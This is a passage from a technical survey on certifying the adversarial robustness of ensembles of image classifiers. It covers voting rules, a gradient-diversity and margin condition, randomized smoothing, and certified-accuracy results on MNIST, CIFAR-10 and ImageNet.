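Mangal and colleagues' voting rule avoids false guarantees, but in their experiments it never certified more images than the best single network. With the networks from the first row of the table, an equally weighted vote certified 0.01% of MNIST images, compared with 95.54% for the best network. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on examples that the earlier ones could not certify, so hardly any image had certificates from a majority of the networks. When Mangal and colleagues trained weights for the votes, nearly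 all the weight usually went to one network.

They then trained three networks on all the data, differing only in their random starting values and the randomness of training. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, an equal vote certified 43.48% of images, while the best single network certified 46.43%. This time the networks were too similar and tended to have certificates for the same images.

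A vote works best between these extremes. Suppose each of three networks certifies the correct class for 50 of 100 images, which makes 150 certificates. If 75 images have two certificates each, the vote certifies all 75. If all three networks certify the same 50 images, the vote certifies 50. In the worst case, 25 images have three certificates and the other 75 have one each, so the vote certifies only 25. Mangal and colleagues used the favourable case as a thought experiment and left open how to train networks that come close to it.

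### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions under which averaging makes an ensemble more robust than its networks. Let $m_j$ be network $j$'s margin over a given rival class and $w_j$ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The gradient $\nabla m_j$ shows how the margin changes as the input moves. If the gradient of each class score changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the prediction is safe within an ℓ2 distance $r$ as long as, for every rival class,

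$$\Big\|\sum_j w_j \nabla m_j\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{r}\sum_j w_j m_j \;-\; \beta r.$$

If the attacker moves the input a distance $r$ in the most damaging direction, the average margin falls by at most $r$ times the length of the average gradient, plus $\beta r^2$ for curvature. Requiring the remaining margin to be at least zero and dividing by $r$ gives the condition.

A large margin raises the right-hand side. Gradients that point in different directions lower the left-hand side because they partly cancel. Suppose two nearly linear networks each have a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1, so each is safe up to a distance of 0.6. If their gradients are perpendicular, the average gradient has a length of 0.71 and the ensemble is safe up to 0.85. If the gradients point the same way, the ensemble is safe only up to 0.6, the same as each network alone.

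Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble, which is looser than their theorem. The necessary condition has $+\beta r$ where the sufficient one has $-\beta r$, so the theorem does not determine whether an ensemble that meets only the necessary condition is robust. The average gradient can also be short without any diversity, if every network's gradient is short.

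The angle between its members' gradients is not enough to predict an ensemble's robustness. In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) give two pairs of linear models with the same angle between their gradients and the same average worst-case error, but the averaged model's worst-case squared error is 8 for one pair and about 7.2 for the other. They also prove that for two ReLU networks, it is NP-hard to compute exactly how much lower the averaged model's worst-case error is than the average of the two networks' worst-case errors.

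Yang and colleagues' condition is also of little use as a certificate. Ordinary networks have no useful limit $\beta$, so Yang and colleagues average each network's scores over Gaussian noise, which guarantees $\beta \le 2/\sigma^2$. Since a margin between probabilities is at most 1, the condition with this value of $\beta$ cannot certify a distance beyond $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\sigma$. Estimating the gradients would also take too many samples.

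Yang and colleagues therefore certify the whole ensemble by randomized smoothing, as if it were one classifier. Smoothing treats the networks as black boxes, so the gradients affect only training, where one penalty discourages pairs of networks from having gradients that add up and another discourages small margins. *CEAR* (2026) also extends smoothing to ensembles, using voting mechanisms to combine the networks.

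The table gives certified accuracy in percent for three networks trained on noisy images that an attack had made harder to classify. The last column adds the two penalties.

| Dataset | ℓ2 distance | Single network | Plain average | Average with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 | 24.0 | 24.9 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.8 |
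| ImageNet | 1.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 30.4 |

Plain averaging helps little. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.5, a single network trained with another method, MACER, reached 23.4% certified accuracy, almost as much as the plain average of three networks. The penalties added about six points at that distance, and in separate tests the gradient penalty accounted for most of the improvement at large distances. On ImageNet, the penalties raised certified accuracy at a distance of 2.0 by about two points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than five points. Certifying the ensemble also takes about three times as much computation as certifying one network of the same size, because every noisy copy has to pass through all three networks.
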